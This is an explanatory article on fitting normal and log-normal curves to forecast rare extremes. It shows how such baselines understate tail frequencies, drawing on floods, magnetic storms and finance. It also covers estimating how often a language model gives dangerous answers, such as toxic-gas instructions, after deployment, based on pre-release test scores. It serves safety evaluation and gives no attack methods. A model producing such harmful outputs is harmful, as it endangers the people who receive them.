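# Log-normal baselines for forecasting rare extremes, and why they understate the tail

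## What a tail forecast is and why people reach for the log-normal

A tail forecast estimates how large or how frequent the rarest values of some quantity will be, using a sample too small to contain them. Engineers use tail forecasts to decide how high to build a levee, and AI developers need them to judge how badly a model might behave once millions of people use it. A common method is to fit a bell curve to all the observations, or to their logarithms, and read the rare values off the far end of the curve. Forecasters often default to this method, which is called the log-normal baseline.

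Suppose a developer runs a language model on 1,000 test prompts and scores each one from 0 to 100. A higher score means the model came closer to revealing something dangerous, and anything above 85 counts as a failure. Half the scores are above 40, and the highest is 73. After release, the model will receive 100,000 prompts of the same kind. How high will the worst of them score? The scores are invented, but the numbers of prompts are realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecast from 1,000 test queries to a deployment of 100,000.

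Counting failures in a test gives little information about rare ones. Zero failures in 1,000 tests rules out, at the usual 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, and a rate just under that would still mean nearly 300 failures among the 100,000 prompts. Larger tests can rule out lower rates, but they still miss failures that are rare enough. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a chat model that will probably give in to a forbidden request on only one prompt in a hundred million. At that rate, a tester who tried a million prompts would have only about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, but it would happen about a hundred times if users sent ten billion. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes rerunning past conversations with a new model and counting what goes wrong, and reports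 that the method works only for behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, a tester can search deliberately for bad inputs, which Schwarzer and Niekum warn may itself be dangerous if the failures are severe, or extrapolate from the scores already collected.

### Quantiles, survival functions and return periods

Extrapolation is possible because a score carries more information than a pass or a fail. A prompt that scores 70 came closer to failing than one that scores 40, even though neither failed. How scores thin out towards the top is evidence about how often scores higher than any observed would occur.

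The survival function S(x) is the probability that an observation exceeds x. The quantile Q(n) is the score that one observation in n exceeds, so that

S(Q(n)) = 1/n.

S converts a score to its rarity and Q converts that rarity back to the score, so the two hold the same information. For the invented test, they look like this.

| Score x | Test scores above x | S(x) | As a quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
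| 40 | 500 | 0.5 | Q(2) = 40 |
| 53 | 100 | 0.1 | Q(10) = 53 |
| 63 | 10 | 0.01 | Q(100) = 63 |
| 71 | 1 | 0.001 | Q(1,000) = 71 |
| ? | 0 | 0.00001 | Q(100,000) = ? |
| 85 | 0 | ? | Q(?) = 85 |

The developer can fill in the first four rows by counting, though the fourth is based on a single prompt. The last two rows are forecasts. One is an extreme quantile, Q(n) for a large n. The other is a tail frequency, S at a fixed threshold, here the danger line of 85. Throughout, m is the number of observations used for the fit (1,000 here), and n is the larger number the forecast covers.

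Most of the 1,000 scores fall between about 20 and 60. That range is the bulk of the distribution, and the rare high values above it are the tail. The boundary between them is not sharp, but the distinction matters because nearly all the data lie in the bulk, while the forecast concerns only the tail.

Q(100,000) differs slightly from the worst of 100,000 scores, which depends on luck and would change with a second batch of 100,000 prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore forecast Q(n), a fixed number close to the maximum. The chance that at least one of n independent observations exceeds Q(n) is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63% for any large n, so the worst score is above Q(n) somewhat more often than below it.

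Hydrologists have long used the same quantity under another name. The "100-year flood" is the flow that a river's highest flow of the year has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding, which makes it Q(100) with one observation per year. Its return period, the average gap between floods of at least that size, is 100 years. The US government adopted the 1% flood as the basis of its flood insurance programme in the 1960s, according to *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, from the US Geological Survey (USGS). The gaps between such floods vary, although the name leads people to expect one per century, evenly spaced. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years over 98 years of records. A house on the edge of the 100-year floodplain has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99^30).

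River records are short, so hydrologists extrapolate too. USGS's *Floods* gives ten years of data as the minimum for estimating return periods, although more years give more confidence. Ten annual peaks contain no direct evidence about a 100-year flood. The uncertainty can be large. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS puts the 100-year flood between 36,600 and 56,400 cubic feet per second, with 90% confidence. The agency says the accuracy of such an estimate depends partly on how well the data fit the chosen probability distribution.

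It also lists changes in land use and climate. A new dam or a newly paved suburb can shift the 100-year flood, so the old record no longer represents the river. Forecasts about language models have the same weakness. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from one distribution, and they note that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Choosing a different curve can't correct for a sample drawn from the wrong distribution, so the comparison of curves below assumes that the sample comes from the right one.

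### The normal and the log-normal

To go beyond the data, a forecaster needs a formula for S(x) that continues past the highest observation. The usual candidate is the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. It has two parameters, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and its density is

f(x) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)).

A normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ has the survival function S(x) = 1 − Φ((x − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative probability, which any statistics package can compute. About 68% of observations lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

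A positive quantity X is log-normal if its logarithm is normal. Its density and survival function are

f(x) = 1/(xσ√(2π)) · exp(−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)) and S(x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ),

where μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of ln X. The median is e^μ. A normal variable moves up or down from its centre by adding and subtracting σ; a log-normal one moves by multiplying and dividing by e^σ. The result is a lopsided curve that never goes below zero and has a long right-hand side.

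Both shapes are common in data because of how small effects combine. When many small independent effects add together, the central limit theorem makes their sum approximately normal. When they multiply, the logarithm of the product is a sum of logarithms, so the logarithm is approximately normal and the product is approximately log-normal. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, give the growth of bacteria as an example. If a typical culture holds a million cells, one extra round of division raises the count by a million, while one round fewer lowers it by only half a million.

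Limpert and Stahel argue that multiplication is the more common case in science, and recommend the log-normal as the "first choice, at least as an approximation". Their evidence includes 1,573 honey samples tested for a chemical called HMF, with a mean of 10.1 milligrams per kilogram and a standard deviation of 11.8. A normal curve with those values would give about 20% of samples a negative amount of the chemical. A log-normal with a median of 6.57 and a multiplying factor e^σ of 2.53 fits well, and puts 95% of samples between 1.03 and 42.

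This is good evidence about the bulk. The top of a 95% range is roughly Q(44), which about three dozen of the 1,573 samples should exceed, and a curve that fits well there can still be wrong at one in 100,000. The choice of curve also matters more further into the tail. For the honey, the normal curve gives about 34 at Q(44) and the log-normal 42, but at Q(1,000) they give 47 and 116. The theorem behind both curves guarantees much less about the far tail than about the middle.

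### Two different uses of the name

The phrase "log-normal forecast" covers two procedures that are easy to confuse, because the dangerous end of the log-normal curve differs between them.

In the first, the forecaster fits a log-normal to a positive quantity, such as an insurance loss or the strength of a storm, and reads the forecast from its long upper tail. Magnetic storms, which are disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field caused by the Sun, are a typical case. The standard index of their strength, Dst, goes back only to 1957, so any estimate of the once-a-century storm needs a statistical model. *Some experiments in extrapolating magnetic-storm intensities to extreme 100-year values* (2019) makes this point and argues on physical grounds that a log-normal is plausible. *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics* (2015) used a fitted log-normal to estimate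 a quantile, putting the 100-year storm at 880 nanotesla or more, with a 95% interval from 490 to 1,187. It used the same curve to estimate a tail frequency, finding that storms stronger than the Carrington event of 1859, taken as 850 nanotesla, should occur about 1.13 times per century, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.41.

The second procedure fits a normal distribution to a score that someone has already transformed. Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probability p of each query, which is the probability that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour in question, such as instructions for making a toxic gas. Many of these probabilities are tiny, and none can leave the range from 0 to 1, so a bell curve fitted to them directly would make no sense. They therefore convert each one to an elicitation score,

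ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, one in a hundred becomes −1.53, one half becomes 0.37 and 99% becomes 4.60. The scores range over the whole number line, and any forecast score converts back to a valid probability. The baseline in their experiments is a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the observed ψ.

The baseline is called log-normal because, if ψ is normal, then −log p is log-normal. But the queries to worry about have p close to 1, so their −log p is close to zero, at the lower end of the log-normal, where the curve has no long tail. On the ψ scale, the forecast depends on the upper tail of a normal curve, which falls away very fast. Nothing in the baseline's construction makes it err on the side of caution, though a reader who knows the log-normal from finance or hydrology as a long-tailed distribution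 could easily assume that it does.

### The appeal of the baseline

With either procedure, the fit takes two numbers, and those two numbers give an answer at every n. For a normal curve the answer is

Q(n) = μ + z(n)·σ,

where z(n) is the same for all data sets: 2.33 for n = 100, 3.09 for n = 1,000 and 4.26 for n = 100,000. For a log-normal one takes the exponential of the result. Jones and colleagues also value the fact that the expected maximum of n draws follows from the fitted curve by calculation.

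The baseline uses every observation, so its forecasts change little from one sample to the next. If the scores are normal, a forecast of Q(100,000) from 1,000 of them has a standard error of only about a tenth of σ, or one point on the invented 100-point scale. Methods from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, use only the highest observations, so their forecasts vary more. Jones and colleagues concede that this is true of their own preferred method, which uses ten scores. They include the log-normal for comparison, to show what a forecaster gains by modelling the extremes instead of extrapolating from average behaviour.

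Habit is probably another reason people use the log-normal. In Squiggle, a small programming language for writing estimates with uncertain numbers, putting "to" between two numbers creates a log-normal with 90% of its probability between them. Someone who types "5 to 50" is thinking of a plausible range. If the remaining 10% is split equally between the two sides, that person has also committed to a one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding about 138 and a one-in-100,000 chance of exceeding about 313, very likely without having thought about either.

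The small standard error has the same limitation. It measures how much the forecast would vary with another sample of 1,000, assuming the curve has the right shape all the way into the tail. Around 95% of the scores that determine μ and σ lie within two standard deviations of the mean, but the forecast is for a point more than four standard deviations away, where the developer has no observations. When can a forecaster trust the far quantiles of a curve determined almost entirely by the bulk of the data?

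## Fitting the baseline and reading a forecast from it

The log-normal baseline takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The forecaster chooses a scale on which the observations look roughly like a bell curve, computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ on that scale, and forecasts

Q(n) = μ + z(n)·σ.

Here z(n) is the standard normal quantile at 1 − 1/n, the number of standard deviations above the mean that one normal observation in n exceeds. If the baseline was fitted on a logarithmic scale, the forecaster exponentiates the result.

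The invented test of 1,000 prompts needs no change of scale because its counts match a normal curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. Q(100,000) is therefore 40 + 4.26 × 10, or about 83. The danger line of 85 is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal observation exceeds it with a probability of 3.4 in a million, or one prompt in 294,000. This value of Q and this probability fill the table rows that counting left blank.

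### Elicitation probabilities and scores

Jones and colleagues mostly obtain a query's elicitation probability p without generating any answers. They fix a sentence that contains the dangerous information and compute the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence, which takes a single run of the model. This probability excludes answers that give the same information in other words. Alternatively, they sample many answers to each query and count how many contain a telltale keyword, which comes closer to the real risk but takes far more computation.

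As a running example, suppose a developer measures p for 1,000 queries, converts each one to an elicitation score ψ = −log(−log p), and finds a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. To turn a score back into a probability, the developer undoes the two logarithms: p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). A query with the mean score has −log p = e³ = 20.1, so its p is e^(−20.1), about two in a billion. For the score that one query in 100,000 exceeds, the steps are

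ψ = −3 + 4.265 × 0.5 = −0.868

−log p = e^0.868 = 2.38

p = e^(−2.38) ≈ 0.09.

A query that rare would produce the behaviour about one time in eleven. The worst of the 1,000 test queries would typically have a p of only about 0.02. Sampling error in μ and σ adds little uncertainty, since shifting them by one standard error either way keeps the forecast between 0.08 and 0.10.

The log-normal for −log p, which has a log-mean of +3 and the same σ, gives the same forecast. The dangerous queries are in its lower tail, so the z term takes a minus sign and −log p = e^(3 − 2.13) = 2.38. The usual log-normal formula, with a plus sign, would give e^(3 + 2.13) = 169 and a p of around 10^(−74), which is the value for the most harmless query in 100,000.

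The second logarithm keeps the fitted probabilities below 1. With only one, the developer would fit a normal curve to log p. If the ψ scores are normal, log p has a mean of −22.8 and a standard deviation of 12.1, and the fitted curve gives one query in 33 a probability above 1. Fitting the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), also avoids impossible probabilities. But for small p the log-odds nearly equal log p, so the mean and standard deviation barely change, and the forecast for one query in 100,000 becomes a log-odds of 29, or a p indistinguishable from 1. The same 1,000 measurements therefore give a forecast of 0.09 on the ψ scale and nearly 1 on the log-odds scale. Here a histogram would rule out the log-odds fit, because the log-odds have a long tail towards tiny probabilities and are clearly not normal. Choosing a scale still means making an assumption about the tail before fitting anything.

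### Three forecasts from one fit

After estimating μ and σ, the forecaster can calculate other quantities besides Q(n). Jones and colleagues use three measures of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest p among n queries, the behaviour frequency is the share of queries with p above a threshold, and the aggregate risk is the chance that n queries produce the behaviour at least once.

The expected worst case of n normal observations is μ + σ·E(n), where

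E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability. The integral has no simple general formula. The writer Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, compares twelve ways of computing it and recommends numerical integration, which a forecaster needs to do only once for each n because μ and σ merely shift and stretch the answer. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives short code for the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n observations, which is twice E(n). For a pocket calculator there is an approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*:

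E(n) ≈ (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴,

for n up to 100 million. At n = 100,000 it gives 4.39, within 0.01 of the integral.

| n | z(n) | Q(n) as ψ | Q(n) as p | E(n) | Expected worst ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.33 | −1.84 | 0.0019 | 2.51 | −1.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | −1.45 | 0.014 | 3.24 | −1.38 |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | −1.14 | 0.044 | 3.85 | −1.07 |
| 100,000 | 4.26 | −0.87 | 0.092 | 4.38 | −0.81 |
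| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | −0.62 | 0.15 | 4.86 | −0.57 |

The expected maximum is slightly higher than Q(n) throughout. The worst of n queries exceeds Q(n) more often than not, and occasionally by a wide margin, which pulls the average up. Jones and colleagues use the expected maximum as the baseline's forecast of the worst query but Q(n) for their own method. At n = 100,000, this makes the baseline's forecast about 0.12σ higher than Q(n) would give.

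A single worst case can differ considerably from the average worst case. A second formula from Balakrishnan and colleagues gives the worst of 100,000 observations a standard deviation of about 0.27σ. The fitted curve also gives the worst case's full distribution, because the chance that all n observations stay below x is (1 − S(x))^n. In the running example, the worst of 100,000 queries has a median p of 0.10, with a 90% chance that its p falls between 0.07 and 0.17. Quantiles convert exactly between ψ and p, but averages do not, so converting the expected worst ψ to p gives a number close to but not equal to the expected worst p.

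To forecast a tail frequency, the forecaster picks a threshold and computes S(x) from the fitted curve. If the developer worries about queries that work more than 10% of the time, the threshold is ψ = −0.83. This is 4.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the forecast is that one query in 135,000 exceeds it. Raising the threshold fivefold, to 50%, moves it to ψ = 0.37, or 6.73 standard deviations above the mean, and lowers the forecast frequency by a factor of nearly a million, to one query in 120 billion.

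Using 1,000 queries to make a statement about one in 120 billion means relying on the fitted curve far beyond the data. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (Paciorek, Stone and Wehner, 2018) describes the benefit and risk of doing this in climate research. It estimates how much human emissions have changed the odds of an extreme season by dividing the season's probability in climate simulations with those emissions by its probability in simulations without them. If the probabilities come from counting, either one is zero when no simulated season was extreme enough, which makes the ratio zero, infinite or undefined. A fitted normal or log-normal never gives zero, and its estimates can vary less than counts do, but the forecaster then relies on the curve matching the true distribution "even far in the tail".

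The third forecast, the chance of at least one event in n trials, depends on what counts as an event. If an event is a query above the threshold, the chance is 1 − (1 − S(x))^n, which is 52% for the 10% threshold and 100,000 queries.

If the event is the behaviour itself, and the model answers each query once, the forecaster needs p̄, the average of p over the fitted curve. Jones and colleagues estimate it by drawing random scores from the curve, but numerical integration also works. In the running example p̄ is about 1 in 10,600, about 50,000 times the median query's p, because a small minority of queries accounts for almost all the risk. The chance of at least one bad answer in n queries is 1 − (1 − p̄)^n, which is 9% for 1,000 queries, 61% for 10,000 and over 99.9% for 100,000.

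So the developer should expect bad answers after release, even though the fit makes a query that produces one half the time extremely unlikely. The forecast of p̄ is also better supported than the other two, because about 72% of it comes from queries less extreme than one in 1,000, where the test has at least some data.

### Moments, likelihood or matched quantiles

The baseline normally uses the sample mean and standard deviation, a method called matching moments. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, gives almost the same fit for a normal curve. The mean is identical, and the standard deviation differs only because maximum likelihood divides the sum of squared deviations by m instead of the usual m − 1. This lowers σ by 0.05% for 1,000 observations and by 5% for ten.

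For a log-normal quantity there are two ways to match moments. The forecaster can take logarithms first and then compute the mean and standard deviation, which is what the baseline does and what maximum likelihood recommends. Or the forecaster can start from the mean M and standard deviation D of the raw values and solve for the parameters:

σ² = ln(1 + D²/M²) and μ = ln M − σ²/2.

This second method is useful when a publication reports only M and D. The formulas reproduce Limpert and Stahel's log-normal when applied to the mean and standard deviation of the honey samples. If the raw data are available, taking logarithms first is usually better, because a few very large observations can dominate D.

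A forecaster can also estimate σ by matching quantiles. On the invented 100-point test, the median is 40 and Q(10) is 53, so σ = (53 − 40)/1.28 = 10.1. Using Q(100) = 63 instead gives (63 − 40)/2.33 = 9.9. The resulting forecasts for Q(100,000) are 83 and 82. They agree because the invented scores follow a normal curve closely. With real scores they may not, and the forecaster must then choose which part of the data should set σ. Matching high quantiles is less precise than using every observation, but it keeps the lowest scores, which have little to do with the danger, from influencing the forecast.

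### Zeros

Zero has no logarithm, so a query with a measured p of zero has no finite score. This happens constantly when p is estimated from sampled answers, but not when the developer computes the probability of a fixed sentence, which can be tiny but is not zero. In their sampling experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 answers per query, and 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had shown the behaviour at all. Ten non-zero values are enough for their ten-score method, but the baseline needs a score for every query.

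In the running example, 100 answers per query would leave about 993 of the 1,000 queries at zero, and even 500 answers would leave about 980. Replacing each zero with some small number can make the forecast badly wrong. Suppose that of the seven remaining queries, five show the behaviour once in 100 answers, one shows it twice and one four times. If the developer replaces the zeros with 0.005, half the smallest measurable value, the baseline forecasts a p of 0.008 for one query in 100,000. With one in a billion, which is close to the true median, the forecast is 0.000009. Both are below the 0.04 already observed in a test a hundredth of the size. The identical replacement scores make σ far too small, and no choice of replacement value restores the spread that sampling failed to measure.

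Dropping the zeros is no better, because the seven remaining queries are a sample of the worst and provide no direct information about the rest. It is sounder to treat a zero as a query whose p is too low for 100 answers to reveal. In a maximum likelihood fit, each zero then contributes the probability of seeing no bad answers in 100, averaged over the fitted curve, so the developer doesn't have to invent a score. Data cut off below a reporting limit need a similar adjustment. The fit will still be imprecise if only seven queries produced any bad answers.

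Some zeros are real, such as the rainfall on a dry day, which is zero however sensitive the gauge. When the data contain such zeros, the forecaster should fit the log-normal to the positive values only and multiply its survival function by the share of positive observations. If it rains on one day in ten, the rainfall exceeded on one day in 1,000 is the amount exceeded on one wet day in 100, so the right z is 2.33, not 3.09.

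### Allowing for estimated parameters

Everything so far treats μ and σ as known, but the forecaster has only estimates from m observations. Overestimates and underestimates of σ do not cancel out. New observations exceed the forecast of Q(1,000) about 2.7 times in 1,000 if the estimate of σ is 10% too low, and 0.34 times in 1,000 if it is 10% too high. The average is 1.5, when it should be 1. The baseline therefore understates the tail slightly even when the data are normal.

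Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025) measured this effect by simulation in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*. They drew thousands of samples of 50 values from a normal distribution, fitted a normal curve to each by maximum likelihood, and checked how often new values would exceed the forecasts. The level forecast to be exceeded once in 200 years was exceeded once in 135 years on average, or 1.48 times as often. The same result holds for a log-normal, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the values.

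An exact correction exists for both curves:

Q(n) = μ + σ·√(1 + 1/m)·t,

where μ and σ are now the sample estimates, with m − 1 in the formula for σ, and t is the 1 − 1/n quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Student's t looks like a normal curve with heavier tails, and the tails get heavier as m shrinks. The square root allows for error in the mean, and t allows for error in the standard deviation. If the data are normal, a new observation exceeds this forecast with a probability of exactly 1/n, averaged over repeated samples. For a log-normal quantity the forecaster exponentiates the result, and the corrected forecast follows what statisticians call a log-t distribution. Its quantiles are well behaved, but its mean is infinite, so it can't supply an expected loss.

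The multiplier of σ depends heavily on the sample size.

| Observations m | Multiplier for Q(1,000) | Multiplier for Q(100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.51 | 8.50 |
| 50 | 3.30 | 4.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.10 | 4.29 |
| Parameters known | 3.09 | 4.26 |

With ten observations, the correction raises the multiplier on σ from 3.09 to 4.51. For a log-normal quantity with σ = 1, this makes the one-in-1,000 value about four times as large. Without the correction, the one-in-1,000 event would happen about eight times as often as forecast. *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) extends the simulations to 18 kinds of curve and to samples of 5 to 200. For the normal curve, matching moments gives a slightly smaller bias than maximum likelihood but leaves most of it, and at 100 observations the bias in the extreme tail is still not negligible.

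A developer with 1,000 scores can almost ignore the correction. In the running example, it raises the forecast for one query in 100,000 from p = 0.092 to p = 0.095, and without it exceedances would occur about 10% more often than forecast. But the correction covers only sampling error in μ and σ, and an error in the shape of the curve does not shrink as m grows.

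## How a small misfit becomes a large error far out

A curve can match the bulk of the data to within a few per cent and still be wrong in the tail by a factor of thousands. The simplest case is a normal curve with the right shape but a slightly wrong σ.

### When only the spread is wrong

Suppose the true σ exceeds the fitted one by a fraction ε, so that ε = 0.1 means 10%. At z fitted standard deviations above the mean, the forecast quantile is μ + zσ and the true one is μ + zσ(1 + ε), so the forecast is too low by

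εzσ.

This error grows in proportion to z, which is slow. Between Q(1,000) and Q(100,000) it increases by only 38%.

The error in tail frequency grows much faster. Far above the mean, a normal curve has

S ≈ e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)),

so log S falls roughly as −z²/2. If the true σ is larger than the fitted one, a threshold that appears to be z standard deviations away is really only z/(1 + ε) away. Substituting that distance gives

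log(true frequency ÷ forecast frequency) ≈ (z²/2)·(1 − 1/(1 + ε)²) + log(1 + ε),

which for small ε is about ε(z² + 1). The proportional error in frequency therefore grows roughly as z squared. The table gives exact values.

| Threshold, in fitted σ above the mean | Forecast frequency | Quantile error, true σ 10% higher | True ÷ forecast frequency, σ 10% higher | True ÷ forecast frequency, σ 20% higher |
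|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 0.2σ | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 0.3σ | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.4σ | 4.4 | 14 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.5σ | 9.6 | 54 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.6σ | 25 | 290 |

If a forecast underestimates σ by 10%, its quantile at five standard deviations is too low by half a standard deviation, which many forecasters could accept. But events beyond that quantile will be about ten times as frequent as forecast.

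For a log-normal quantity, the shortfall of εzσ is on the log scale, so the forecast is too low by a factor of e^(εzσ). The log-normal fitted to the honey samples puts the one-in-100,000 value at about 344 milligrams per kilogram. If the true σ were 10% higher, that value would be 511, and one sample in 19,000 would exceed 344.

An error in the mean has less effect on the tail than an equal error in σ. If the fitted mean is too low by 0.1σ, every quantile is too low by the same 0.1σ. An event at z = 5 is then 1.7 times as frequent as forecast, compared with 9.6 times when σ is too low by that amount. For small errors of equal size, an error in σ changes the frequency z times as much as an error in the mean, so it matters more at any threshold beyond one standard deviation. *An Introduction to Trends in Extreme Weather and Climate Events* (Meehl, Karl and colleagues, 2000) applies this result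 to temperature, where a 1°C change in the standard deviation alters the frequency of extreme heat more than a 1°C change in the mean.

If the log-normal shape is right, the standard error of σ estimated from m observations is about σ/√(2m). For 50 observations that is 10%, so a tenfold error in the frequency at z = 5 is not unusual. For 1,000 observations it is 2.2%, which still changes that frequency by a factor of about 1.8. Sampling error will almost never reach 10% with 1,000 observations, but a wrong shape can easily have the same effect as a 10% error, because the σ that fits the bulk of the data may not fit the tail.

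### The right mean and spread, but the wrong shape

Return to the developer whose 1,000 elicitation scores have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the true scores follow a logistic distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The logistic is another symmetric bell curve, with the survival function

S(x) = 1/(1 + e^((x − μ)/s)), where s = σ√3/π ≈ 0.551σ.

The logistic distribution's cumulative curve never differs from the normal's by more than about 0.023. The two look so alike in the middle that people often use the logistic as a convenient substitute for the normal, but Bowling, Khasawneh and colleagues (2009) caution in *A logistic approximation to the cumulative normal distribution* that the logistic has longer tails.

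Far above the mean, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and S is close to e^(−(x − μ)/s). The tail is exponential, so each further standard deviation divides the frequency by the same factor, about 6. On a normal curve, the divisor grows with distance from the mean. It is about 110 between four and five standard deviations, and about 290 between five and six.

The logistic's quantiles follow from solving S(x) = 1/n, which gives Q(n) = μ + s·log(n − 1).

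| One query in | Normal fit, in σ above the mean | Logistic truth, in σ above the mean | Increase in σ the fit would need | Forecast p | True p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.33 | 2.53 | 9% | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 3.81 | 23% | 0.014 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 5.08 | 37% | 0.044 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 4.26 | 6.35 | 49% | 0.09 | 0.43 |

The developer has estimated μ and σ without any error, yet for one query in 100,000 the forecast is 0.09 and the truth is 0.43. A better estimate of σ would not help, because no single σ makes a normal curve match the truth at every frequency. As the fourth column shows, σ would have to be 5% lower to match at one in ten, 9% higher at one in 100, and 49% higher at one in 100,000.

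### Quantile errors and frequency errors

A forecast of 0.09 when the true value is 0.43 is a serious mistake, but it is off by less than a factor of five. The error is much larger when forecasting how often a query exceeds p = 0.43. The true rate is one in 100,000, but that point is 6.35 standard deviations above the mean of the fitted normal, so the forecast is one in 9 billion.

| Queries with p above | Baseline's forecast | Truth | Forecast too low by a factor of |
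|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,300 | 44 |
| 0.43 | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 0.50 | 1 in 120 billion | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |

The quantile error and the frequency error both measure the gap between the same two curves on a graph of log S against the score. The quantile error is the horizontal distance between the curves, which is 2.08 standard deviations at the height for one in 100,000. The frequency error is the vertical distance at a given score. For a given horizontal distance, the vertical distance is larger when the curves are steeper.

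Between 4.26 and 6.35 standard deviations, log S for the normal falls by about 5.5 per standard deviation. Multiplying that by the distance of 2.08 gives 11.4, and e^11.4 is about 90,000. For the logistic, log S falls by only 1.8 per standard deviation, which gives a factor of 44 over the same distance. The baseline therefore understates the frequency by a factor of 44 at the score it forecasts and by a factor of 90,000 at the true score. Such a factor means little unless the threshold is also given.

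Jones and colleagues calculate the behaviour frequency by inverting the quantile forecast, finding the n at which Q(n) reaches the chosen threshold. Under a normal curve, Q(n) rises so slowly that increasing n from 100,000 to 9 billion adds only 2.08 standard deviations. A modest error in Q(n) therefore produces an enormous error in n. In their measured forecasts, too, the baseline understated the risk more often than it overstated it.

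Climate scientists disagreed about the 2010 Russian heat wave because some were explaining its size and others its probability. That July, western Russia was more than 5°C hotter than the long-term average. One group of researchers concluded that the heat wave was mainly natural. Another estimated an 80% probability that the July record would not have occurred without recent warming. *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* (Otto, Massey and colleagues, 2012) used large sets of climate simulations for the 1960s and the 2000s to show that both could be right. Between those decades, a heat wave of that size went from occurring once in 99 years to once in 33, while a once-in-33-years heat wave became about 1°C hotter. Warming thus accounted for a small part of the heat wave's size and about two-thirds of its probability. Otto and colleagues treat the figures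 as illustrative because the simulations ran 3°C too hot and had to be corrected.

Which error matters depends on the decision. An engineer building a levee for the 100-year flood needs a quantile, and a forecast that is off by half a standard deviation may use a little extra concrete or leave the levee somewhat too low. A developer with a fixed danger threshold needs to know how often scores cross it. Suppose this developer would refuse to release a model if any of 100,000 queries produced the behaviour more than half the time. The baseline puts the chance of such a query at less than one in a million, but if the scores are logistic, the chance is 39%.

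The forecast chance of at least one bad answer is much more accurate, because it depends mostly on less extreme queries, where the curves are still close together. The average p over all queries is one in 10,600 under the fitted normal and about one in 3,900 under the logistic, so the baseline understates it by a factor of less than three. For 1,000 queries, the chance of at least one bad answer is 23%, compared with a forecast of 9%.

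There is no limit to how far a model can misstate the frequency of an extreme event. In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, explained a hedge fund's losses by saying the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2011) examines that remark. Under a normal distribution, a one-day loss that large should happen about once in 10^135 years. Even if the true σ had been five times the assumed one, each such day would have been a one-in-3.5-million event, and several in a row would still be very hard to explain. *Table of normal tail probabilities* recommends questioning any model that gives astronomically long odds against something that has already happened.

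### Why a good overall fit is weak evidence

The developer could easily have missed that the scores were not normal. Out of 1,000 scores, the normal curve predicts 159 above one standard deviation, 23 above two and 1.3 above three, while the logistic predicts 140, 26 and 4.3. The count above two standard deviations varies by about five through chance alone, so it can't be used to tell the curves apart. Above three, the predictions differ by only about three queries.

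The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of fit, measures the largest vertical gap between the sample's cumulative curve and the fitted one. For 1,000 observations, the usual 5% cutoff is a gap of 0.043. The true gap here is about half that, so the test would usually fail to detect the misfit. That cutoff is too lenient when the curve is fitted to the same data. With the proper cutoff, about 0.028, the test would detect the misfit more often.

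A test based on kurtosis, which gives heavy weight to observations far from the mean, would do even better. Bowling and colleagues give the logistic a kurtosis of 4.2, against 3 for the normal. The kurtosis of 1,000 normal scores would rarely differ from 3 by more than 0.3, so a developer who chose this test could detect the misfit.

A misfit can cause a large error far out even when the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't detect it. Suppose a distribution follows the normal curve up to Q(1,000), and only its top thousandth falls off at the logistic's slower rate. The p for one query in 100,000 is then 0.30, still more than three times the forecast. But the distribution's cumulative curve differs from the normal one by less than 0.0003 everywhere, which is over a hundred times too small for the test to detect. On average, a sample of 1,000 contains only one score from that top thousandth.

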